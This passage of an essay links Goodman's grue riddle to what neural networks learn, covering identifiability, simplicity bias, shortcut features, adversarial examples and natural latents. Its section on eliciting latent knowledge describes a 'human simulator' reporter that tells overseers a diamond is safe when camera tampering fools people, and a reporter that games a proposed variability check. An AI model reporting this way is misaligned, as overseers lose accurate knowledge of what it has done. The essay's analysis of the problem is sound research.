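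*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) does not need labels for the mines. The latent variables form clusters, each with a normal distribution, and the key condition is that no rotation, stretch or shift maps the whole set of clusters onto itself. In general, two clusters are enough to meet this condition, whereas earlier results with labels needed more than 2d groups for d normal latent variables. The proof also restricts how the latent variables produce the observations. The result is the most direct reply to the symmetry argument because it assumes that the symmetry is absent.

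Some positive results are too weak to separate colour from size. *DSReg* cites a 2026 theorem that recovers latent variables only up to a rotation, and a rotation is what mixed colour and size in the first place. Agreement between networks is also insufficient, because they could all contain r. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes the claim that every training run yields the same representation from the claim that this representation matches a component of the process behind the data.

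The added assumptions are often reasonable, but they are claims about stones and cameras, much like the facts of gemology that Norton uses to break Goodman's symmetry. A learner that recovers colour from photographs taken before 2036 will keep recovering it from later photographs only if they are produced in the same way.

### Quus and the two reporters

Kripke's quus, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, provides a simple test for a learned function. A network trained on all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 can get every one right whether it computes plus or quus. Its designers can enter 68 and 57 and see whether the answer is 125 or 5, without having to wait for a date as the gemologist does.

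That settles what the network outputs, but it doesn't answer everything Kripke's sceptic asked. If the network answers 124, it could be an adder that has made a mistake, or it could be correctly computing some third function that gives 124. We can explain the answer from the network's internal numbers, but we can't tell from them which description is right. People call the answer a mistake because they wanted the network to add, so the sceptic can put the original question to them.

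Quus replaces t with a large number, and an example from AI safety replaces it with a plan that people cannot follow. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes in camera images and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict those images correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal variables.

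The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses these variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases, where people are confident of the right answer. At least two reporters would fit that training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether that position is inside the vault.
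- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

If the people made no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers in training, so they have the same error. Their answers differ when a plan fools the camera in a way no person would notice, and the simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. If some of the human answers were wrong, the simulator would fit the training data better, because it would reproduce the mistakes.

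One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator ignores everything a person could not see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible given the video. Its answers would vary more but would still not reliably indicate whether the diamond is there. When simulating a person is much easier than translating the predictor's internal state, this trick is also easier than translating.

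The human simulator is a case of predictive gerrymandering, with "true" in place of "green", but it is harder to expose than a grue classifier. Anyone can check a grue classifier in 2036 by looking at an emerald. New cases expose the simulator only if somebody can supply the right answer, and the cases that matter are those in which people looking at the video get it wrong. Some researchers therefore look inside the network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) uses probes to search for internal patterns that track the truth even when the output is false. But a probe trained only on cases people can check may find the pattern for what a person would believe, just as a probe trained before t may find r.

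## What trained networks are found to have learned

Training may rarely produce a network with grue-like concepts, even if such a network could fit all the data. All 1,024 rules for Goodman's marbles fit the first ninety-nine draws, but a learner may reach some of them far more often than others. Researchers have measured such preferences in small networks. They have also tested whether the predictions of accurate networks depend on concepts people would recognize.

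### How strongly networks prefer simple rules

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied rules that answer 0 or 1 for every list of seven yes-or-no values. There are 2⁷ = 128 such lists, and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules. They trained networks on 64 of the lists until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better on the test than random guessing.

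To measure the networks' bias before training, researchers set a network's parameters at random, noted which rule it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. They estimated each rule's complexity, K, from how well the list of its 128 answers compresses. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity halved it. But the number of rules with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, which cancels this effect. A random network was therefore about as likely to compute a simple rule as a complex one, even though nearly all rules are complex.

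A slightly weaker preference for simple rules would not offset the greater number of complex ones. If a rule's probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), where K is its complexity in bits, the rules at one level of complexity would together be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as those at a level 100 bits lower. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the networks' random parameters from a wider range. The simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, but complex rules were so numerous that training usually ended on one more complex than the target. When the target rule was simple, these networks made many more test errors than networks with the stronger preference. Both kinds did badly when the target was very complex.

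This comparison is the main advance on Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They had found the same preference for simple functions in a smaller network but could not vary the strength of that preference, so some other property of the network might have explained why it generalized well.

The experiment also fits the Bayesian account of the emeralds, in which only the prior separates hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Mingard and colleagues used the random networks as a prior to predict how complex the rules found by training would be. The predictions closely matched the results of a thousand training runs for each of three target rules. Networks with a weaker preference for simplicity again made more errors on photographs of objects and images of handwritten digits, although the researchers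 could not calculate the probabilities directly for these tasks. They note that the training procedure may add other preferences, especially in large models.

The rules differ only in their answers, so the experiment bears on predictive gerrymandering, and at first it seems to favour green. Suppose two of the seven inputs are s and c from the emerald classifier, where s marks green stones and c marks dates from t onwards. Green is then a copy of s, while grue is slightly more complex because it is 1 when exactly one of s and c is 1.

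The emerald case requires a harder test, because Mingard and colleagues drew their training inputs at random, so training normally covered both values of every input bit. The gemologist's network would have to be trained only on the 64 inputs with c = 0 and then tested on the 64 with c = 1. Training would leave the weights on c at their starting values, as with p and q in the emerald classifier, and here those values are random.

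A preference for simple rules also depends on what the inputs stand for. Suppose an engineer replaces the green sensor with a grue detector, which reports r, the quantity that is 1 for grue stones. Before t, r equals s for every stone, so the two training sets are identical, and training from the same starting point produces a network with the same parameters. A network that copies its first input has learned green if a green sensor supplies that input after t, and grue if a grue detector does. Real cameras respond to light and not to the date of first examination, so in practice we can expect green, but because of how people build cameras and not because the network prefers simple rules.

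### Simple rules that people did not want

A preference for simple rules can also lead a network away from the human concept and toward a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people want to use the network. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe a 2016 program that learned to pick out criminals from portraits with high accuracy. Critics found that it was sorting them by whether the person frowned.

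This is predictive gerrymandering without a switch date. "Criminal" and "frowning" applied to nearly the same portraits, but they differ whenever a law-abiding person frowns at the camera. Testing on held-out portraits from the same collection would not have revealed the problem. Unlike grue, the rule is simple. Deng and Varzi point out that learning theory answers Goodman's riddle by preferring the simplest explanation of the data, and that here the simplest explanation was nonsensical.

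*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a bias against simple solutions to hard problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution to a visual task probably relies on something superficial. The researchers train a deliberately small network on the same data and treat its success as a warning that the data contain a shortcut. This seems sensible for portraits, but it would be bad advice for emeralds, where the simple rule is right. Anyone who applies it must already have some idea of how hard the problem is. As Norton argued about induction in general, that judgement depends on facts about the subject, not on the form of the rule.

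Language models allow a more direct test, because a user can put a few examples in the prompt and see how the model continues. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted versions of GPT-3 with examples whose labels fitted two rules at once, such as one based on a text's sentiment and another based on its punctuation. They then tested the models on texts for which the two rules gave different labels. The models had a strong bias towards sentiment over punctuation. Instructions could shift such biases, but strong biases were hard to overcome.

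Punctuation is much easier to detect than sentiment, so these models were not simply using the rule that takes the least computation. A likely explanation is that people label texts by sentiment far more often than by punctuation, and the models learned this pattern from human writing. If so, the result resembles Goodman's entrenchment more than a preference for short programs. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

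One could test for grue itself by giving a language model dated examples that fit both an ordinary rule and a rule that switches at a time t, then asking about a case after t. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, though one may well exist. An unfamiliar object with an invented property would make a better test than emeralds. Language models learn from text that calls emeralds green and from philosophy that discusses "grue", so the expected answer about emeralds would show little about how they generalize.

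### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The frown rule gives wrong answers once conditions change, but a network can also rely on concepts that people don't use and still get its own task right. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this in a network that predicts planetary orbits.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

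The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer's predictions depended on Newton's concepts, a little extra training should be enough to make it output forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it this extra training (called fine-tuning) on about 9,000 solar systems. They then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to five random samples of 1,000 predicted forces each.

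The program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. In a check on the method, the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictor was a simple one that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I think the formulas show something weaker. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the same rule produced the forces in each. When a search returns five unrelated formulas for one rule, probably none of them describes the rule well.

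The formulas support this reading. Two of the five depend only on m₁, and another, F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)), depends only on m₂. One of these symbols must stand for the planet's mass, which never exceeded a thousandth of our sun's mass in the simulation. If the formulas use solar masses as the unit, at least one of these three is practically a constant. This does not change the important finding that the transformer did not extend a small sample of forces as Newton's law would.

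A more general test gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Afterwards it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

For orbits alone, this looks like representational gerrymandering, because the network predicts the right positions but doesn't seem to use Newton's quantities to do so. It then gives wrong answers when reused to predict forces, as with the sorting machine that read r as green. The evidence about its internal variables is indirect, though, because fine-tuning tests how a network learns something new and might fail to use information the network already contains.

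Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current language models in 2025. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of its estimates for the other positions were poor, though it had been trained on text that includes plenty of physics. The formulas fitted to its estimates were simpler than the transformer's but still wrong. The experiment was small, and newer models might recognize the pattern.

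### Whether the coordinates were to blame

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own list of 768 numbers. These numbers started out random, so before training, the lists for two neighbouring bins were no more alike than the lists for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system.

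Training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues found that, in the finished transformer, the best weighted sum of the 768 numbers accounted for only 86% of the variation in the bins' true coordinates. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map cannot work out distances accurately, so it has little chance of finding a force that depends on distance.

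Using fewer bins helps. In a simpler problem with one coordinate, D training examples and V bins, they found that the unexplained share of the variation was about

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, and making up for this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Liu and colleagues instead removed the bins and gave the network ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training orbits so that the network would learn to handle small errors in its own earlier predictions.

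They then varied how many past positions the network received. If a planet's position is r_i at step i and the time between steps is Δt, then for short steps Newton's laws give approximately

r_(i+1) = 2r_i − r_(i−1) + a_i(Δt)²

where a_i is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only the last two positions has to work out a_i, which amounts to finding the force. A network with a long record can instead fit an ellipse through the past positions and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues report that this is what happened. Networks with a long record learned Kepler's ellipses, and networks with a short one learned Newton's forces.

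A network can make much the same predictions using either the ellipse or the force as an internal variable, so this experiment also concerns representation. Neither variable is grue-like, because people use both. The result suggests that the failure Vafa and colleagues found comes from design choices, not from a general limit of transformers.

But restricting the record to recent positions builds in part of the answer, namely that only the present state matters. Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass, while the earlier simulation varied it from half to five times the sun's. When the mass varies, two positions are not enough to predict the next one. The network would need at least a third, because it would have to infer the star's mass as well as the force.

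### Othello boards that allow the same moves

Coordinates cannot explain Vafa and colleagues' results for the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of 64 squares. Each move is one of 60 squares, so there is no smooth quantity for bins to break up. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, although its input never included the board.

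People would say the transformer succeeds because it keeps track of the board. To test this, the researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the transformer on 100 labelled examples. If it sorts games by their boards, two games that reach the same board by different moves should get the same label, and games that reach different boards should often get different labels. The first two rows of the table give scores for this, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The last row comes from a separate test with much more training.

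| Test | Transformer with no earlier training | Transformer trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different labels | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Saying whether black or white has more pieces | 75% | 96% |

Learning to predict moves made the transformer worse at distinguishing different boards. Vafa and colleagues suspected that it grouped boards by which moves they allow, because only the legal moves matter for its original task. Consistent with this, its score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not. They also trained another type of network to reconstruct the board from a game. When it got the board wrong, its reconstruction often allowed exactly the same moves as the right board.

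Players hardly ever use the concept "boards that allow the same moves", but it works well for predicting legal moves. This is a mild case of representational gerrymandering, since people easily understand the concept once someone points it out. The network must also retain a good deal of information about the board itself, because earlier training helped it so much in counting pieces.

As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, the method is seriously limited because researchers must name a concept before they can test for it. The training task led them to consider legal moves, but if a network relied on a category nobody had thought of, the test would show only that the network was not using the board.

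### One picture from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a case in which networks give the same outputs for every possible input, so no later case can distinguish them. Each small network draws a single picture. It takes the coordinates of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows everything the network can do. Each internal unit also produces a number for every pixel, so the researchers could view each unit's values as a picture too.

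Kumar and colleagues studied networks from Picbreeder, an earlier project that evolved pictures over many generations without a fixed target. One of these networks draws a skull. The researchers trained another network to draw the same skull by the usual method, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error. The evolved network built the picture from regular parts and reused them. In the trained network, information about a single feature was split among disconnected units, and units that should have been independent affected one another, which the researchers call a "fractured entangled representation".

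Kumar and colleagues compare this to badly written software, in which a programmer has copied the same calculation into many files. The program can give correct answers, but changing one copy doesn't change the others. In the same way, a network might use separate sets of units for arithmetic in physics problems and arithmetic in calculus problems. Training that improved its arithmetic in calculus would then not improve it in physics.

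This is clear evidence of representational gerrymandering, but only in networks that draw one picture each. Kumar and colleagues raise it as a possibility for large models and say they have not demonstrated it there. They don't claim that the usual training method always has this effect, or that evolution is a better way to train. They started from a picture of a skull that an evolved network had already drawn, so an orderly network for it was guaranteed to exist, but ordinary training did not find it.

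*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how the difference could matter, since two representations can agree on every observation and still disagree when someone intervenes on them. Kumar and colleagues saw this when they changed individual weights. The changes were much better at varying meaningful features of the picture in the evolved networks. The same kind of test separated programs A and B in the emerald example, where changing c affected only one program's answer.

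It can be hard to tell whether two internal methods are really different. An example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 7 + 8 = 3 because the hours start again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained on such sums had learned to use angles. Each hour on a clock is 30 degrees, so 7 and 8 are at 210 and 240 degrees, which add up to 450 degrees. That is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

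*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, found that other networks trained on the same kind of problem work differently. They take the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. For 7 and 8 the midpoint lies at 225 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, the same answer as before. This fails for opposite hours such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The networks handle these cases by using several clocks on which the numbers appear in different orders.

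In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these apparently different methods are versions of one algorithm. Roughly, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the groups together leave only one. The disagreement is partly about the level of description. Adding angles and halving distances are different steps, but at a more abstract level both networks place numbers on circles and combine information from the circles to find the answer. We therefore have to decide how much detail counts as a difference before concluding that a network has strange concepts.

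### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

Image classifiers seem to use features that are strange at any level of description. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses a well-known case. Researchers changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for people to notice, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. The same altered images often fool other networks, even into giving the same wrong answer, although researchers first assumed that they exploited flaws peculiar to one network.

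Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2019. They altered photographs so that a trained network misclassified them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images, and it still did well at classifying ordinary, correctly labelled photographs that it had never seen.

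The network could have learned to recognize cats in real photographs only from the tiny alterations to its training images, so these alterations must contain patterns that go with real cats, even though people can't see them. Ilyas and colleagues also removed such patterns from ordinary training images. Networks trained on these images were harder to fool but less accurate on natural photographs.

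A network that relies on these patterns mostly agrees with people about which ordinary photographs show cats, but not about altered photographs. This is predictive gerrymandering, though someone has to create the altered photographs to reveal it. It is also representational gerrymandering, because the network reaches its correct answers using different patterns from the ones people use.

Buckner thinks the finding deepens Goodman's riddle. Goodman compared "green" with "grue", a predicate that nobody wanted to project and that had no successful predictions of its own. Networks have used the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found to make successful predictions about new photographs, and people reject these patterns only because they cannot perceive them. Quine's appeal to an evolved sense of similarity explains why people rely on some features and not others, but it does not show that the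 others are unfit for projection. Buckner suggests that some sciences might advance faster by using such features. He speculates that networks may predict how proteins fold by detecting patterns too complex for people to grasp.

According to Buckner, the patterns that networks learn may be artifacts rather than real properties of cats or proteins. Artifacts are by-products of a method, but they can still help with prediction. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where a light source was, although there was no flare in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest would give him the visual disturbance of a migraine as he cycled. The disturbance was not a feature of the forest, but it was a perfect sign that he was there, because it happened nowhere else in the country.

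This distinction is useful because predictive success cannot show which concept a network has learned. Test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so success on them is like success with emeralds before t. It rules out the possibility that the network only fitted random noise in the training set, but it gives little information about how the network will perform on photographs from a new kind of camera.

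Buckner proposes two ways to tell real patterns from artifacts:

- **Trying different methods.** If networks of different designs, trained in different ways, all detect a pattern, it is less likely to come from any one method.
- **Intervening.** Medication that stopped the migraine would not change the forest. If altering a pattern in a protein reliably changed how it folded, that would be good evidence that the pattern was real.

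Neither is decisive. Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to manage without interventions, and that what counts as an artifact depends partly on the purpose. For example, a director who wants lens flares in a film won't treat them as defects.

Later work has limited what one can conclude from the 2019 experiment. Several research groups discussed it that year in the journal *Distill*, and Buckner reports that even the sceptics reproduced and extended the results. One contributor, Gabriel Goh, distinguished patterns that are useful in combination from patterns that only mix a useful visible feature with a useless invisible one. Buckner sees little reason for science to keep the mixed kind, since the visible feature alone would predict just as well. Another contributor, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial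 examples are just errors.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a test much like the one Buckner proposed. Earlier experiments had used networks that learn from labelled images. Li and colleagues checked whether the invisible patterns also help networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. The patterns were far less useful to those networks, while features that people can see remained useful across training methods.

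This counts against treating the invisible patterns as properties of cats. The patterns look more like shortcuts that suit one way of training. This also suggests a more mundane reason why one altered image can fool many networks. Networks trained in the same way on similar photographs may share artifacts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a pattern is real.

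## Natural latents: when two predictors' concepts can be translated

Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from minds with little in common. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth expects such agreement to be normal, because he thinks the world itself favours some concepts over others. If this natural abstraction hypothesis is true, people should be able to translate most of what an accurate predictor has learned into their own terms.

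### Three claims in one hypothesis

An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that leaves out most details of a thing but keeps what one needs to predict its effects elsewhere. The hypothesis combines three claims:

- **The world allows short summaries.** To predict what a turning gear will do to the rest of a machine, one needs a few numbers such as its speed. The motion of each atom doesn't matter, because noise drowns out such details before they can affect anything far away.
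- **Many kinds of mind find the same summaries.** An animal or a network that has to predict the gear will come to track its speed, because doing without it would take far more computation or data.
- **Human concepts are among them.** "Speed", "tree" and presumably "green" are summaries of this kind, so other minds should have them too.

The claim that different minds converge on the same useful summaries is bolder than the claim that such summaries exist, which few people doubt. A predictor with grue-like concepts would be a counterexample to the bolder claim.

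### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one predictor's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Two predictors, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of their values. Each uses a latent variable to explain what the two parts have in common, but Alice's latent may be quite unlike Bob's.

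Take two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of their molecules. Temperature meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation.** A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing about one region by measuring the other.
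- **Redundancy.** A latent Λ is redundant if either part alone fixes it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A thermometer in either region gives the temperature.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. (For systems with many parts, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that one can still recover the latent after leaving out any one part. With two parts, the weaker and stronger forms are the same.)

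Real cases usually meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that the parts still share given the latent. The redundancy error, ε_red, is an upper bound on the entropy H(Λ | X) for each part X. This entropy is the average number of bits that someone who knows X still needs to specify Λ. It is 0 if X determines Λ, and 1 if Λ remains as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

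Their main theorem concerns any two latents, Λ and Λ′. If Λ mediates with an error of at most ε_med, and Λ′ is redundant with an error of at most ε_red for each part, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

With no errors, Λ therefore fixes Λ′ completely. The proof of this exact case is short.

1. Because Λ′ is redundant, one can compute a copy of it from X₁ and another from X₂, and the copies always agree.
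2. Because Λ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and so are the two copies.
3. For a given value of Λ, let p be the probability that Λ′ has the value v. Independence makes the probability that both copies equal v come to p². But the copies always agree, so that probability is also p.
4. Hence p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. Each value of Λ leaves only one possible value for Λ′.

In the approximate case, each copy adds an error of ε_red, and imperfect independence adds ε_med.

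If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's, whatever else it contains. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information in different forms.

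### Two thousand tosses of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Let Λ be the bias, and let Λ′ be whichever of heads or tails came up more often in the first batch.

The bias mediates exactly, since the tosses are independent given the bias. The winner of the first batch is nearly redundant. The second batch has a different winner only about 2% of the time, almost always because the bias is close to a half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch is still missing 0.058 bits about the winner of the first. The theorem then gives

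H(winner | bias) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

So any predictor that has learned the bias can infer the winner with little uncertainty. A direct calculation puts that uncertainty at about 0.04 bits, well below the limit. With 100 times as many tosses in each batch, all these figures would be about ten times smaller.

Each part has to be a large batch of tosses. A single toss gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy fails if every toss is a separate part. For a similar example with 1,000 die rolls, *calculating natural latents via resampling* recommends grouping the rolls into two or three chunks.

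The winner is not a natural latent because it leaves out too much of what the batches share. If one batch has 700 heads, the other will probably have about 700. The batches share nearly four bits of information, and the winner accounts for less than one. The exact bias accounts for all the shared information, but no finite batch determines the bias exactly. The bias comes closer to meeting a looser redundancy condition, which requires only that the second part add little information about the latent once the first is known. Here the second batch adds about half a bit. Latents that meet the looser condition are called stochastic, and those that meet the strict one are called deterministic.

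In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that whenever two variables have an approximate stochastic natural latent, they also have a deterministic one with comparable errors (∃ means "there exists"). One step of the proof was invalid, and a new proof did not appear until 11 August 2026. Because the first proof failed, the new one needs independent checking before anyone builds on it.

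### Alice says green and Bob says grue

To apply the theorem to colour, imagine a newly discovered mineral. Gemologists expect its specimens to be all green or all blue, and consider the two equally likely. They will examine one batch in 2030 and another in 2034. Alice's latent is whether the mineral is green or blue, and Bob's is whether it is grue or bleen.

Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything that could happen before t. Either batch alone determines both Alice's latent and Bob's, so both latents are natural. Each latent also determines the other, as the theorem requires. The mineral is grue in Bob's terms exactly when it is green in Alice's. A translator who relied on this result would match "grue" with "green", and the translation would fail in 2036.

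Now suppose gemologists first examine the second batch in 2040.

| Colour in 2030, then in 2040 | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue, blue | 1/2 | 0 |
| Green, blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue, green | 0 | 1/2 |

Alice and Bob still agree about each batch taken alone, but they disagree about every combination, which is the disagreement that Goodman's riddle is about. The theorem assumes that they agree about combinations, so it does not apply here and gives no reason to reject grue.

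Like the VC dimension, mediation and redundancy do not favour Alice's model over Bob's. Either batch determines whether the mineral is green in her model and whether it is grue in his, so both models have an exact natural latent. The two conditions depend only on which values of X₁ go with which values of X₂, and exchanging "green" and "blue" in the later batch just renames the values of X₂.

The theorem is more useful against gerrymandered representations. Suppose Bob expects the batches to match, as Alice does, but stores this as "grue before t and bleen afterwards" or "bleen before t and grue afterwards". They now agree about all combinations, so the theorem applies, and Bob's latent must determine the mineral's colour however oddly he stores it. The theorem therefore limits how alien an accurate predictor's variables can be.

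The theorem is still a limit on information, and it doesn't guarantee that Bob has a separate variable for colour. If each of two photographs determines both the colour and the size of a stone, the pair of quantities is a natural latent. But so is the rotated pair from Locatello and colleagues' proof, in which each variable mixes colour with size. The theorem lets us translate one pair into the other as a whole, but it doesn't determine which pair we should call colour and size.

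### When the predictors almost agree

Real predictors never agree exactly, and near agreement does not guarantee that their concepts can be translated if it is measured by extra logarithmic loss, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, which also appears in Solomonoff's theorem. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample.

The counterexample has a channel with a million-bit input, X₁, and a million-bit output, X₂. One predictor assigns almost all its probability to the hypothesis that the channel copies its input perfectly. The other assigns almost all of its probability to the hypothesis that the output is random noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, so their distributions are only about 50 bits apart. The first predictor's natural latent is the whole million-bit message.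 Under the second predictor's distribution, the input and output are almost independent, so an empty latent is natural, with an error of about a billionth of a bit.

Green and grue provide a smaller example. Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 1/36,526 to a switch at t, and Bob assigns the same probability to no switch. Their distributions are about 15.2 bits apart, but the colour of the 2030 batch is an almost exactly natural latent for both. Two predictors can still draw opposite conclusions from the same natural latent. If that batch is green, Alice expects green in 2040 and Bob expects blue.

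One repair is to use a resampled latent, formed by redrawing each part at random given the others. In the channel example, the two predictors' resampled latents still contain very different amounts of information, but the predictors agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, although it loosens as the number of parts grows. The instability may also not be a fault, since a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly make a scientist replace one theory, along with all its concepts, with another.

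### Who divides the world into parts

Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how we divide the system into parts. Imagine two particles on a line, either both to the left of zero or both to the right, and each at a random distance of up to a metre from zero. Either position alone reveals the side, and given the side the positions are independent, so the side is a natural latent. But we could also describe the particles by their midpoint and the displacement from one to the other. The midpoint still reveals the side, but the displacement gives no information about it, so under this description the side is no longer redundant and is not a natural latent.

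Wentworth answers that physics already supplies the parts. Things affect their neighbours first, so it makes sense to divide the world into local regions, and it doesn't matter how one describes the contents of each region separately. This is reasonable for gases and gears, but physicists do use midpoints and displacements and would find it odd to call them unnatural. Like Norton's reply to Goodman, this answer breaks the symmetry with a fact about the world that we know from induction.

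The dependence on parts also allows several equally useful sets of concepts. For any fixed pair of parts, all exact natural latents are equivalent, so different sets can come only from dividing the world differently. Scale is one source of such differences. A gear's speed matters to someone across the room, but it is lost in noise for an observer in another galaxy. Present AI systems learn mostly from photographs and text that people made at a human scale, so any resemblance between their concepts and ours may be due to this shared material. A system that learned from very different instruments might divide the world differently.

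### Information that nobody can use

Another objection is that the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled with such a function still determines the original, so the translation is perfect by the theorem's standard, even though nobody could carry it out. Wentworth has accepted that the theory needs an account of how minds encode their concepts. He and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and leave it to the predictors to work out which words refer to which latents.

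The theorem also doesn't show that natural latents are common. An exact one exists only if some quantity computable from either part accounts for everything the parts share, and many pairs of variables have no such quantity. The theorem doesn't show that minds will use natural latents where they exist, either, though Wentworth and Lorell argue for this more informally. Every mediator determines the natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest mediator, and a system with little room to store information about one part when predicting another should tend to store just that. The natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, so it should suit a system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail.

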